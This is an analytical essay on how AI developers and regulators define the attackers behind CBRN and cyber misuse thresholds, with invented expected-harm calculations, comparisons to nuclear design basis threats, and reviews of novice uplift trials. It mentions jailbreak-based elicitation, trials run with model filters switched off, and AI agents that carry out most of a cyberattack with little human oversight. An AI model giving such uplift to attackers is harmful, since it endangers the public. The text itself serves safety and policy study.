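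Two hypothetical models show the effect. Model A greatly speeds up a team's work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a leading specialist. Model B replaces the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19. Only Model A would have crossed the threshold in February, and only Model B would have crossed it in May.

Models like A will probably appear first, since speeding up experts is easier than replacing the best of them. Zhang reports that testers of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, tended to think it could be a "force multiplier" for research but could not produce truly novel insights. The May revision raised the threshold for models of this kind.

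In February, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes, and warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon become impossible. Three months later it adopted a definition that makes it easier to rule out a model that only speeds up experts. The timing may make some readers suspicious. Anthropic says the new text better tracks the threat it is worried about, which is reasonable because Aum's failure with biological weapons suggests that a rich group can still lack the right expertise. Convenience may also have played a part, and the published changelog doesn't show how much each consideration mattered.

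Anthropic names other attackers when it describes how strong safeguards should be. For known weapons, it thinks developers should be able to argue that their models won't make "individual users and relatively small teams" much more dangerous. For novel weapons, safeguards should also withstand well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. Once AI can automate most AI research, they should withstand even users backed by "top-tier states". In a February 2026 goal, archived in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic also anticipated state-sponsored attackers with large teams working on jailbreaks. The attacker Anthropic assumes therefore depends on the threshold and on the attacker's task.

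### Cyber thresholds that name no attacker

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what the model can do and don't specify the user's skill, money or equipment. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is "Critical" if it can attack well-defended systems with little or no human guidance.

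Meta's wording is similar. It refers to work that would take expert teams a month or more, which indicates how much human labour the model replaces but not who would use it. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's cyber abilities, as Zhang notes, even though the company's scaling policy has no cyber threshold.

Developers have good reasons to leave the attacker out of their tests and thresholds. When an agent carries out the whole task, the user's skill may hardly matter. In RAND's experiment, for example, Claude Code solved every challenge with only simple instructions. A test without human participants is also cheaper and quicker. Finally, a threshold that describes only the model still applies when nobody is misusing it. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the systems that a Critical model might attack, and the Hugging Face break-in involved no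 human attacker.

Money is the main thing these thresholds leave out. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that whether a model "can" do something depends partly on the token budget. Suppose finding and exploiting a serious flaw costs $20,000 in tokens. That is twice the largest budget in RAND's OC2 but only 2% of the largest in OC3. A professional hacker working alone couldn't afford the attack and a large criminal group easily could, but the model would have the same rating in both cases.

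The results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Cyber have the same limitation. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. The model also helped to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI has its own experts and a great deal of computing power, so these results don't show what a criminal with $1,000 could do.

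OpenAI considers the attacker when deciding that cyber risk deserves a threshold, but leaves the attacker out of the threshold itself. It monitors a type of risk most closely only if AI makes a new outcome possible, and it counts an outcome as new if existing tools could not achieve it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An attack that only states could carry out before would therefore count as new if AI let a small gang do it.

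OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly fills this gap. OpenAI says it published the document in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements, and that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The top cyber tier still doesn't specify an attacker, but the middle tier repeats most of the High threshold and adds that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations". Testers therefore know to consider a group rather than a state, but a small organisation could be five friends or a gang with as many staff as Conti.

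### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers models that help with CBRN attacks or cyberattacks by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing an attack's impact. OpenAI uses almost the same words in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The first criterion fits weak attackers best and the second also covers strong ones, so the definition includes nearly every attacker but doesn't specify how much money or skill to assume.

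Companies that sign the Code have to think about attackers, including how many might misuse a model and what capacity and motivation they have. They also have to state which attackers their security measures are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code's requirements on attackers are more explicit for theft than for misuse. A signatory has to say whom it is keeping away from its model weights, but it can define its CBRN and cyber risk tiers mainly by what the model can do.

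California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law concerns catastrophic risks, where a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, for example. "Expert-level" describes the help rather than the user, so the same standard applies to a student and a virologist.

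SB 53's cyberattack provision covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude did most of the work, but people made a handful of important decisions. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that amounts to meaningful oversight. If it does, the provision could exclude an attack directed by a skilled human team even though it would cover the same attack by an unsupervised agent.

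Under the law's definition of catastrophe, companies also have to consider weaker attackers. The framework OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements sets the minimum at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the company's own *Preparedness Framework* sets it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Someone who could kill 60 people with a model's help would meet only the legal threshold, and more people could plausibly do that than kill thousands.

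NIST's draft guidance is more direct, using the threat profile described in the first section, but each developer has to fill in the profile itself. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. They recommend analysing each risk by where people deploy the model, where the threat comes from and which abilities make the harm possible. An assessor who follows this method has to describe more than the model, unlike OpenAI in its cyber thresholds, but still has to decide how capable the attacker is.

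None of these texts defines a standard attacker that every developer must plan for. A regulator in California can check whether a company followed its own framework, but would find it much harder to show that the company had planned for the wrong attacker.

### Undefined terms and the case for flexibility

Zhang's main criticism is that developers rarely define the words they use for attackers. Readers can't tell what makes someone an expert, how much money a well-resourced group has, or where low skill ends and medium skill begins. Some of these developers say they want realistic tests. Meta, for example, wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries", and Microsoft wants testers to allow for the resources attackers would have. Nobody can check whether a test meets these aims without knowing who the attackers are. For example, testers can't tell from the word "well-resourced" whether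 to give a model 5 attempts at a task or 100.

An attacker's education alone doesn't determine how much a model helps, either. In the first section's calculation, the model raised the chance of success for only one of the two biology graduates, because the other couldn't get the materials. Both fit Anthropic's description of a person with a basic technical background, so whether the model "significantly" helps such people depends on details the description leaves out, such as access to materials.

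In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common failings was that companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept. A numerical limit would make it harder to justify describing attackers vaguely. If a company said that it would accept no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful attack each year, it would have to estimate how many attackers there were and how often each kind would succeed.

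Anthropic has since answered some of this criticism with its example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. Of the attributes in Zhang's scheme, the example gives a good idea of the team's money and knowledge of the field but leaves out its size, equipment, time and skill with AI. Magic's older description of an undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power covers knowledge, money and time. It also shows how a single label can mislead. Few undergraduates have $1 million, so an assessor who read only "undergraduate" would imagine a much weaker attacker.

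Developers give several reasons for keeping their policies flexible. Anthropic argues that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. When it loosened its testing rules in 2024, it said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that specific methods quickly went out of date. It now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe. It admits that developers can then disagree about what counts as a strong argument, and would like independent bodies to judge.

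OpenAI also relies on an overall judgement of the evidence. It sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, so the threshold's exact position matters less. This is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI still needs to define "an expert", because nobody can rule out dangerous help to an expert without knowing what the expert can already do.

These arguments support changing tests more than they support leaving attackers undefined. A developer can replace an outdated biology test and still assume the same attacker, such as a team of five with $3 million, two recent PhDs, a rented laboratory and two years to work. Dollar figures do go out of date, since $1 million of computing power supports a much stronger attack now than when Magic wrote its policy in 2024. But a developer can revise them when it updates its policy, and Anthropic issued five versions of its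 policy between February and July 2026.

Precise descriptions also carry legal risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, and a court could more easily judge a promise about a team with $3 million than one about a "well-resourced" team, so a cautious lawyer might prefer the vague version. Anthropic reduces this problem by giving its figures as an example in a footnote. Testers then know roughly what team to imagine, and the company can still consider a poorer team with an unusually good biologist.

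## Should safeguards be set for the common attacker or the capable one?

Developers can design safeguards mainly to stop novices, who are numerous, or expert teams, who are rare but more likely to succeed. Stopping experts usually costs more and hinders a larger number of legitimate users. The choice depends on how much more harm each group would do with a model than without it, which nobody can estimate precisely.

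### Expected harm from novices and experts

The harm that a model adds through a group of attackers is:

added harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × damage per success

The table applies this to two groups. All the figures are invented.

| | Novices | Expert teams |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 0.5 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.01% | 5% |
| Chance of success with the model | 1% | 15% |
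| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Added deaths expected a year | 990 | 50,000 |

For novices, the calculation is 10 × 0.0099 × 10,000 = 990. For expert teams, it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 50,000, or about 98% of the total.

Counting attacks instead of deaths would lead to the opposite conclusion. The model adds about one successful attack by novices every 10 years and one by experts every 20 years. It also raises novices' chance of success a hundredfold, but experts' only threefold.

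The ranking depends heavily on the damage figures. Novices become the bigger problem if a successful expert attack kills fewer than 19,800 people, only about twice as many as a successful novice attack kills in this example. Both death tolls are far higher than any non-state attackers have caused with CBRN weapons. Aum Shinrikyo's two sarin attacks killed at least 20 people.

We can't judge from history whether the expert figures are reasonable. They imply that, even without AI, an expert team would kill a million people about once every 40 years. No such attack has ever happened, but at that rate there would still be a 29% chance of going 50 years without one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says more generally that thresholds for rare, severe events are hard to set because there are no reliable estimates of the risk.

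Analysts also seem less sure about damage (severity) than about attempts and success. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses all three to assess how wars other than those between great powers could affect catastrophic terrorism. In one of its assessments, increases in attempts and success are "likely or probable" (55–75% on the British intelligence scale it follows), while an increase in severity is only a "realistic possibility" (40–50%). Severity is what puts experts ahead of novices in the table.

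The formula also assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try. If it does, the calculation has to compare total harm with and without the model. Suppose the model encouraged more novices, so that they made 100 attempts a year instead of 10:

With the model: 100 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10,000

Without the model: 10 × 0.0001 × 10,000 = 10

The added harm would be 9,990 deaths a year, ten times the earlier figure. Novices would have to make about 500 attempts a year to match the expert teams.

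### The case for novices

People with a basic technical education far outnumber experts, and their number could also grow faster. Training a virologist takes years, but a capable model could make a novice more dangerous in an afternoon. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that when AI lowers the skill an attack requires, attacks become much more frequent and the typical attack becomes larger.

Novices are also hard to deter or detect. Police often discover groups through informants or intercepted messages, but someone who works alone has no accomplices to inform on them. A novice may not have the career or security clearance that a specialist might lose by behaving suspiciously.

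In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Safeguards against novices can be fairly narrow. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for complete instructions for a known weapon, so a developer can refuse such requests without disrupting much research.

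The main objection is that most novices would fail anyway. The table assumes that a model makes a novice a hundred times as likely to succeed, much more than studies have measured. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If a novice's chance of a successful attack rose by the same factor, from 0.01% to 0.047%, the model would add 37 expected deaths a year instead of 990. Even that may be too high, because writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out. But models have improved quickly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is still difficult to assess how much a lack of materials limits attackers.

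The case for designing safeguards around novices is stronger in cybersecurity, where attackers need no special materials and already make huge numbers of attempts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticise developers for concentrating on unlikely but dramatic events. Their example is Meta's threshold for a model that can break into a fully updated, well-protected company network from start to finish. A developer that watches only for this could miss gradual improvements in the techniques criminals use every day.

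### The case for expert teams

An expert team can use a model's help because the team already has most of what it needs. In August 2026, according to CSIS, researchers used AI to design thousands of possible genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed specially adapted models, expert staff and extensive laboratory work, so a novice with the same AI could not have repeated it. CSIS concludes that AI may do more for well-resourced laboratories and capable insiders.

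Experts could also cause worse outcomes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes a distinction OpenAI drew in 2024 between giving people access to information about known biological threats and helping them develop new ones. Novices mostly need access to that information, while only people with considerable expertise could do much with help on a new threat, against which existing vaccines and treatments might not work. Lukošiūtė and Swanda likewise expect the greatest impact when an attacker is extremely capable and determined to cause a lot of harm.

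Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that AI safety work concentrates too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They think this leaves terrorist groups and states dangerously under-examined. They also object to the focus on viruses, because testing whether a model helps someone make a virus provides little evidence about chemical weapons or explosives. They warn that someone who uses AI to plan a chemical attack today may be practising for a biological one.

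However, very few experts want to commit mass murder, and a team has to keep all its members loyal and quiet, so the figure of 0.5 attempts a year is probably the most doubtful number in the table. If the other numbers are right, though, expert teams remain the bigger problem unless they try less than about once a century.

Experts may also need a model less than other attackers do, as the virologist in the first section did. This applies less to teams than to individuals, because a team with skilled microbiologists might still lack someone who knows how to release what they make, and a model could fill that gap.

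Safeguards designed for experts won't necessarily stop novices. An expert's dangerous question may look like ordinary research, while a novice may need simple explanations of a well-known method. A filter trained to recognise advanced virology could miss a question about a common industrial poison. A developer worried about both groups therefore has to test its safeguards against both.

### What happens when risk models vary the attacker?

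Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, replaced invented numbers with estimates. Their formula is similar to the one above, but divides the number of attempts into two parts and measures damage in dollars:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack by attackers ranging from OC1 to OC5 on RAND's scale. For each one, they estimated the loss without useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a future AI that could solve every task in two sets of hacking tests.

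Murray and colleagues calculated the chance of success with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities where the probability of each depends on the ones leading into it. For example, a ransomware gang's chance of getting into a company's network depends on the hardest test its AI can pass, and the gang's chance of then spreading through the network depends on having got in. The probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, as in the first section's calculation. A computer repeats the calculation many times with different values from the experts' ranges, producing a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

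With the AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine cases. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by OC1 attackers, because AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about victims. Losses fell for espionage by OC5 attackers and for ransomware used against large companies by OC3 attackers. Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

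The two decreases may not be real. Human experts made estimates for only one case, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used an AI model to simulate five cybersecurity experts. Its answers included the possibility that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but its ranges also tended to be narrower than the ones used for attacks without AI. Narrower ranges can lower an average even when there is no reason to think attacks have become less harmful. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but costs $1 billion 1 time in 100. The average is about $11 million. An estimator who ignores the rare disaster would answer "about $1 million", which is more than 90% lower.

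In the one case that both the human experts and the AI estimated, the experts predicted a much larger increase in losses, by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons. Only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, so their answers are uncertain too.

The results partly support the idea that AI will attract new attackers. In the estimates, AI increased the number of gangs targeting small companies but hardly changed the number targeting large ones. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in losses, partly because policing and a lack of infrastructure limited attempts in the AI estimator's figures. This fits poorly with the evidence from 2026 of criminals using agents against many targets at once. The estimates are based on 2025 models and may already be out of date.

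The choice of cases also affects what the method can find. Murray and colleagues left out hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure because these were unrealistic without AI. But if AI made such attacks possible, they could be among its most important effects. The researchers recognise that if nobody attempts an attack today, the baseline is zero, so they cannot sensibly say how many times larger the risk has become.

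They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume in their models that attackers can get around all of an AI model's safeguards and that defenders don't improve. They also count only economic damage, and the experts may have given too little weight to rare disasters. The method could be applied to biological attacks, but there would be even less data.

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for setting risk thresholds. They object that current thresholds class a model as either dangerous or safe. They also warn that developers who leave the attacker out of a threshold may underestimate what an expert could do. In a case study, they break phishing down into parts such as message quality, choice of targets, number of attacks and defences. The case study shows how to build a threshold but does not propose a final one.

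A network could include the attacker's skill as one of its uncertain quantities. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of attackers are novices with a 1% chance of success and 10% are experts with a 20% chance. The average chance of success is:

(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 2.9%

If new evidence suggested that experts made up 20% of attackers, the average would rise to 4.8%. The assessor wouldn't have to decide in advance which group to plan for, and could see which one contributed more to the average. This still requires an estimate of how many attackers belong to each group, and nobody has a good one for biological weapons.

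### Do states belong in the profile?

States are the most capable attackers, but a state that already has a biological weapons programme may gain little from a model. It may also be able to train its own model or steal one, and then the safeguards on a public model won't make much difference. Treaties, sanctions and the threat of retaliation probably restrain such a state more than a developer can.

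But not all states have such programmes. Suppose a model raises one state's chance of making a working weapon from 90% to 92%, and another's from 5% to 35%. If each state makes one attempt every 50 years and a success kills a million people, the model adds 400 expected deaths a year through the first state and 6,000 through the second. These figures are invented, and this calculation suits states less well than terrorists, because a state may build a weapon to threaten its enemies and never use it. Still, the example suggests that a developer shouldn't dismiss every state just because the most advanced ones would gain little.

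Leaving out states would exclude almost every attacker who could build a nuclear weapon. VCDNP (2025), a Vienna research centre on disarmament and non-proliferation, considers a non-state group unlikely to be able to build a modern one. It recommends concentrating on the security of nuclear materials and facilities. Weaker attackers still matter there, because a group that could never build a bomb might try to steal material or sabotage a power station to release radiation.

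States can also make other attackers more capable. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* predicts that AI capabilities will spread through both traditional and new channels, which it says would very likely increase terrorists' chance of success. An expert team with secret state support might have far more money, equipment and protection than its size suggests.

Under Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, the answer depends partly on whether other countries and companies accept common rules. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Parties bound by such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. No such regime exists yet, so for now the attackers to protect against would include states with advanced AI programmes of their own.

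### Where should worst-case planning stop?

A developer that relied on expected harm alone could justify almost any restriction by imagining an attacker who could do enough harm. Suppose that an attack could kill 100 million people and that a model raises an expert team's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. With 0.5 attempts a year, the model adds 50,000 expected deaths a year, the same as in the first table. No test could distinguish such a small increase in the chance of success from no increase.

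Legitimate researchers would bear much of the burden. Suppose that 100,000 honest biologists and 5 malicious experts use a model, and that a filter blocks 90% of the malicious experts and 2% of the honest biologists. The filter would stop 4 or 5 attackers and obstruct 2,000 researchers, some of whom might be developing vaccines. It could still be worthwhile if the attackers were dangerous enough, but the lost research could also lead to deaths.

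Developers can reduce this burden by exempting people they trust. Anthropic already exempts some users from its filters. Exemptions would help most of the 2,000 researchers, but an expert attacker with a job at a respected laboratory might also qualify. According to the FBI, the person who mailed the anthrax letters in 2001 had such a job.

The usual alternative is to plan only for realistic attackers. Anthropic says it is concerned with teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". This sensibly excludes far-fetched attackers, but it also gives a developer some freedom to decide whether its model is dangerous. Suppose a company's limit is a 5 percentage point increase in a team's chance of success. Its model adds 10 points for a team with one virologist, but only 2 for a team with three, which needs less help. If the company decides that only the larger team is realistic,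 the model passes.

A company might make a change like this honestly, because researchers had found good evidence that small teams always fail. It might also move the threshold because its model had come too close to it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened, so the timing of Anthropic's May 2026 revision invites suspicion.

Zhang suggests that developers describe the attacker before they test the model, much as medical researchers publish their plan of analysis before a trial. This would stop a company from choosing the attacker to suit the result, but the company could still guess how its next model would perform and revise the description before testing. A stronger check would be for an outside body to set the description for every company, and the nuclear industry already has such a system.

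### The design basis threat

A design basis threat is an official description of the possible aims and capabilities of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to withstand. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) gives countries a step-by-step method for writing one and keeping it up to date. The guide is for governments, regulators and the companies that run nuclear sites, and it covers attacks on computers as well as physical attacks.

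The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains that the design basis threat defines the most severe attack that guards at a US nuclear power station must be able to repel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes it, and operators use it to plan their defences and train their guards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC decided that parts of it were too weak, and in 2007 it expanded the description to include attackers who work in several teams and enter from several directions. Congress also requires regular exercises in which a mock attack force tries to defeat the guards.

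Nuclear plant operators in the US don't have to withstand every attacker. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts them from designing plants to survive an attack by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person". A newer set of licensing rules contains the same exemption, under the title *Attacks and destructive acts*. Defence against such enemies is the government's job, since a power company can't reasonably maintain military defences.

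This arrangement limits worst-case planning because the operator knows which attack to prepare for and the government is responsible for anything stronger. The operator also can't switch to assuming a weaker attacker when its guards do badly in an exercise.

A regulator that relies on past attacks may still miss a new kind. The 2007 changes suggest this, since they came only after a disaster. Companies can also lobby the regulator to assume a weaker attacker, because guards are expensive. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the NRC had revised its design basis threat. It said the process made some changes appear to reflect what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against, rather than the threat itself.

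### Could AI developers use the same system?

A government agency could write a standard set of attacker profiles for AI developers, such as a novice working alone and an expert team with $3 million. Every company would then test its models against the same profiles. The agency could keep sensitive details secret, as nuclear regulators do, and revise the profiles as models and attackers changed.

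Governments have information that would improve these profiles. Hersman and Nelson point out that companies lack classified intelligence about terrorists and states, while governments don't fully understand what the models can do and can't see companies' data on suspicious users. They propose partnerships in which people with security clearances work with both kinds of information. CSIS recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with other agencies to develop separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states.

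The division of responsibility would be harder to copy. Guards at a power station only have to hold off a stronger attacker until help arrives. If someone abroad misuses a model, the government may not know unless the developer reports it, and the victims may live in a country that had no say in the safeguards. Nobody can recover every copy of a stolen or open-weight model the way soldiers can retake a power station.

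An exemption for foreign governments would let developers ignore one of their main threats. State-backed hackers often attack private companies and are among the people most likely to try to steal a model. But it may be unreasonable to require a company to defeat the most capable states on its own. *Implications of the AI security gap* quotes RAND's finding that experts disagree about whether this is possible. Some thought the third of RAND's five security levels would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the top states' most important operations.

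The nuclear arrangement also works only because the government accepts responsibility for the stronger attackers. For biological misuse, the government would have to screen orders for genetic material, watch for unusual outbreaks and prepare vaccines. CSIS reports that the US government's updated framework for screening genetic orders was due in August 2025 and is still unfinished. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons and give policymakers recommendations for detecting them, but it can't make governments act on its advice. If a developer planned only for novices and left expert teams to the state, there might be nobody properly prepared to stop those teams.

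## How do attacker assumptions change the results of capability tests?

Developers can't test a model on real attackers, so they use students, scientists, sets of questions or simulated networks. That choice determines which attacker the results apply to. A trial in which undergraduates work alone for a few weeks can't show how much the same model would help a team with two PhDs and $3 million.

### Where the attacker enters a test

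Each of the six attributes in Zhang's scheme corresponds to a decision testers must make, such as how much effort to spend on elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can). Zhang suggests how to match each decision to the attacker.

| Attribute | Decision in the test | Zhang's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | How much elicitation to do | Simple jailbreaks for a basic user; retraining and custom tools for an expert |
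| Prior domain knowledge | Which steps to leave to the model | Supply the steps the attacker could already do alone |
| Organisation | One person or a team | Several sessions, with different roles for team members |
| Infrastructure | Which software and equipment to provide | State which tier the test environment represents |
| Money | How much to spend | Match the budget to the attacker's |
| Time | How long to allow | Include time to get used to the environment |

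Testers also set the baseline by deciding what the control group may use. In the two largest trials with novices, the control group had the internet but no AI, so the results show how much AI helps beyond the internet alone rather than how much a newly released model helps beyond earlier models.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the randomised trial mentioned in the first section, is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. It recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. Half had a background in biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques.

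For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They had five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers set the goals, gave no instructions and allowed unlimited attempts. Seventy-seven of the participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

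Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the effect of AI remained uncertain. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

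Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference, but it probably didn't make novices three times as likely to succeed.

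The figures above include 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without it succeeded in growing cells. Both groups did better than in the full sample, but AI's relative benefit hardly changed (1.28 times instead of 1.25). A determined attacker would probably be more like these 128 people than like the full sample, so the full sample may understate how often such an attacker would succeed.

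The trial represents a novice who has a free, well-stocked laboratory but works only four hours a day, can't study at home and can't ask anyone for help. A real attacker would have to find the laboratory and materials, a step the trial left out, but could work longer hours and might know a biologist. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Novices answering questions

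*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, mainly by researchers at the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports how 57 novices performed on eight sets of computer-based problems. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task, with or without AI.

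AI raised the novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. The figure of 4.16 quoted in the first section appears to be an odds ratio, since the paper gives its confidence interval as an odds ratio.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22%. A novice could score well by copying a model's answer without understanding it, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the novices' higher score with AI doesn't mean they had become better virologists.

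AI gave no benefit on one long virology task, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper containing the key method, and they suspect that this removed the need for AI to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, so the result is less reliable than the others. If their explanation is right, a model could greatly help a novice who doesn't know about the paper but do nothing for a student who has already read it. Testers who hand out the paper are in effect assuming an attacker who already knows the method.

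### Planning trials, and why the results differ

Anthropic has run trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that the trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. The paper objects that developers' trials usually test a single model, although an attacker could combine several. It also says that earlier uplift studies were very small, and that some had 8 to 10 participants.

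| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based problems | Planning trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices | Novices |
| Work | Laboratory tasks | Questions, design and coding | Written plans |
| Result | No significant difference in completing the core tasks | Accuracy about 3.5 times as high with AI | Notable uplift |
| Attacker represented | Novice who already has a laboratory and materials | Novice who needs information or a design | Novice who needs a plan |
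| Main omission | Acquiring materials | Laboratory work | Carrying out the plan |

The novices gained more on computer-based problems than in the laboratory. Better models don't explain the difference, because participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Stronger safeguards can't explain it either, because the models' filters were switched off only in the laboratory trial.

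The most obvious explanation is that someone in a laboratory has to carry out the model's advice by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Their ratings fit the argument that physical skill is a barrier.

But physical skill doesn't fully explain the laboratory result. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. Participants struggled more with assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could fix these mistakes even if users' physical skills didn't improve, so the result may go out of date quite quickly.

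Poor elicitation may also have affected the results. Over the eight weeks, participants used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million each, and 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But people who used AI more were not significantly better at growing cells. If elicitation was the problem, participants probably needed more skill with AI rather than more time with it. The researchers had given everyone four hours of training.

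All three results could be true of the same model. An assessor worried about a novice working alone should give the most weight to the laboratory trial. If the novice has a partner who can do the laboratory work, the other two studies become more relevant.

### One attempt, five attempts or a hundred

Testers often let a model try each task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt works. Zhang asks whether 5 or 100 attempts would better reflect an attacker's time and money. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

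P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to two invented models. The first has a 2% chance of success per attempt. The second has a 10% chance per attempt on one fifth of the tasks and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts allowed | Same chance on every task | Only a fifth of tasks solvable | Attacker this fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | A spy who would alert the target by failing |
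| 5 | 10% | 8% | A lone microbiologist with months to work but little money |
| 100 | 87% | 20% | A criminal group running automated attacks on many targets |

If a company's threshold were a 50% success rate, the first model would be well below it after 5 attempts and well above it after 100, while the second model would never reach it. Testers who allowed only one attempt couldn't tell the two models apart, so they would have to run the extra attempts, rather than rely on the formula, to find out what a richer or more patient attacker would achieve.

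The formula also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, as a hacker usually can. But suppose a model writes 100 laboratory plans and 2 of them would work. A novice who picks one at random still has a 2% chance of success. An expert who can discard 90 of the bad plans and picks at random from the remaining 10 has a 20% chance. In biology, extra attempts may therefore help experts much more than novices.

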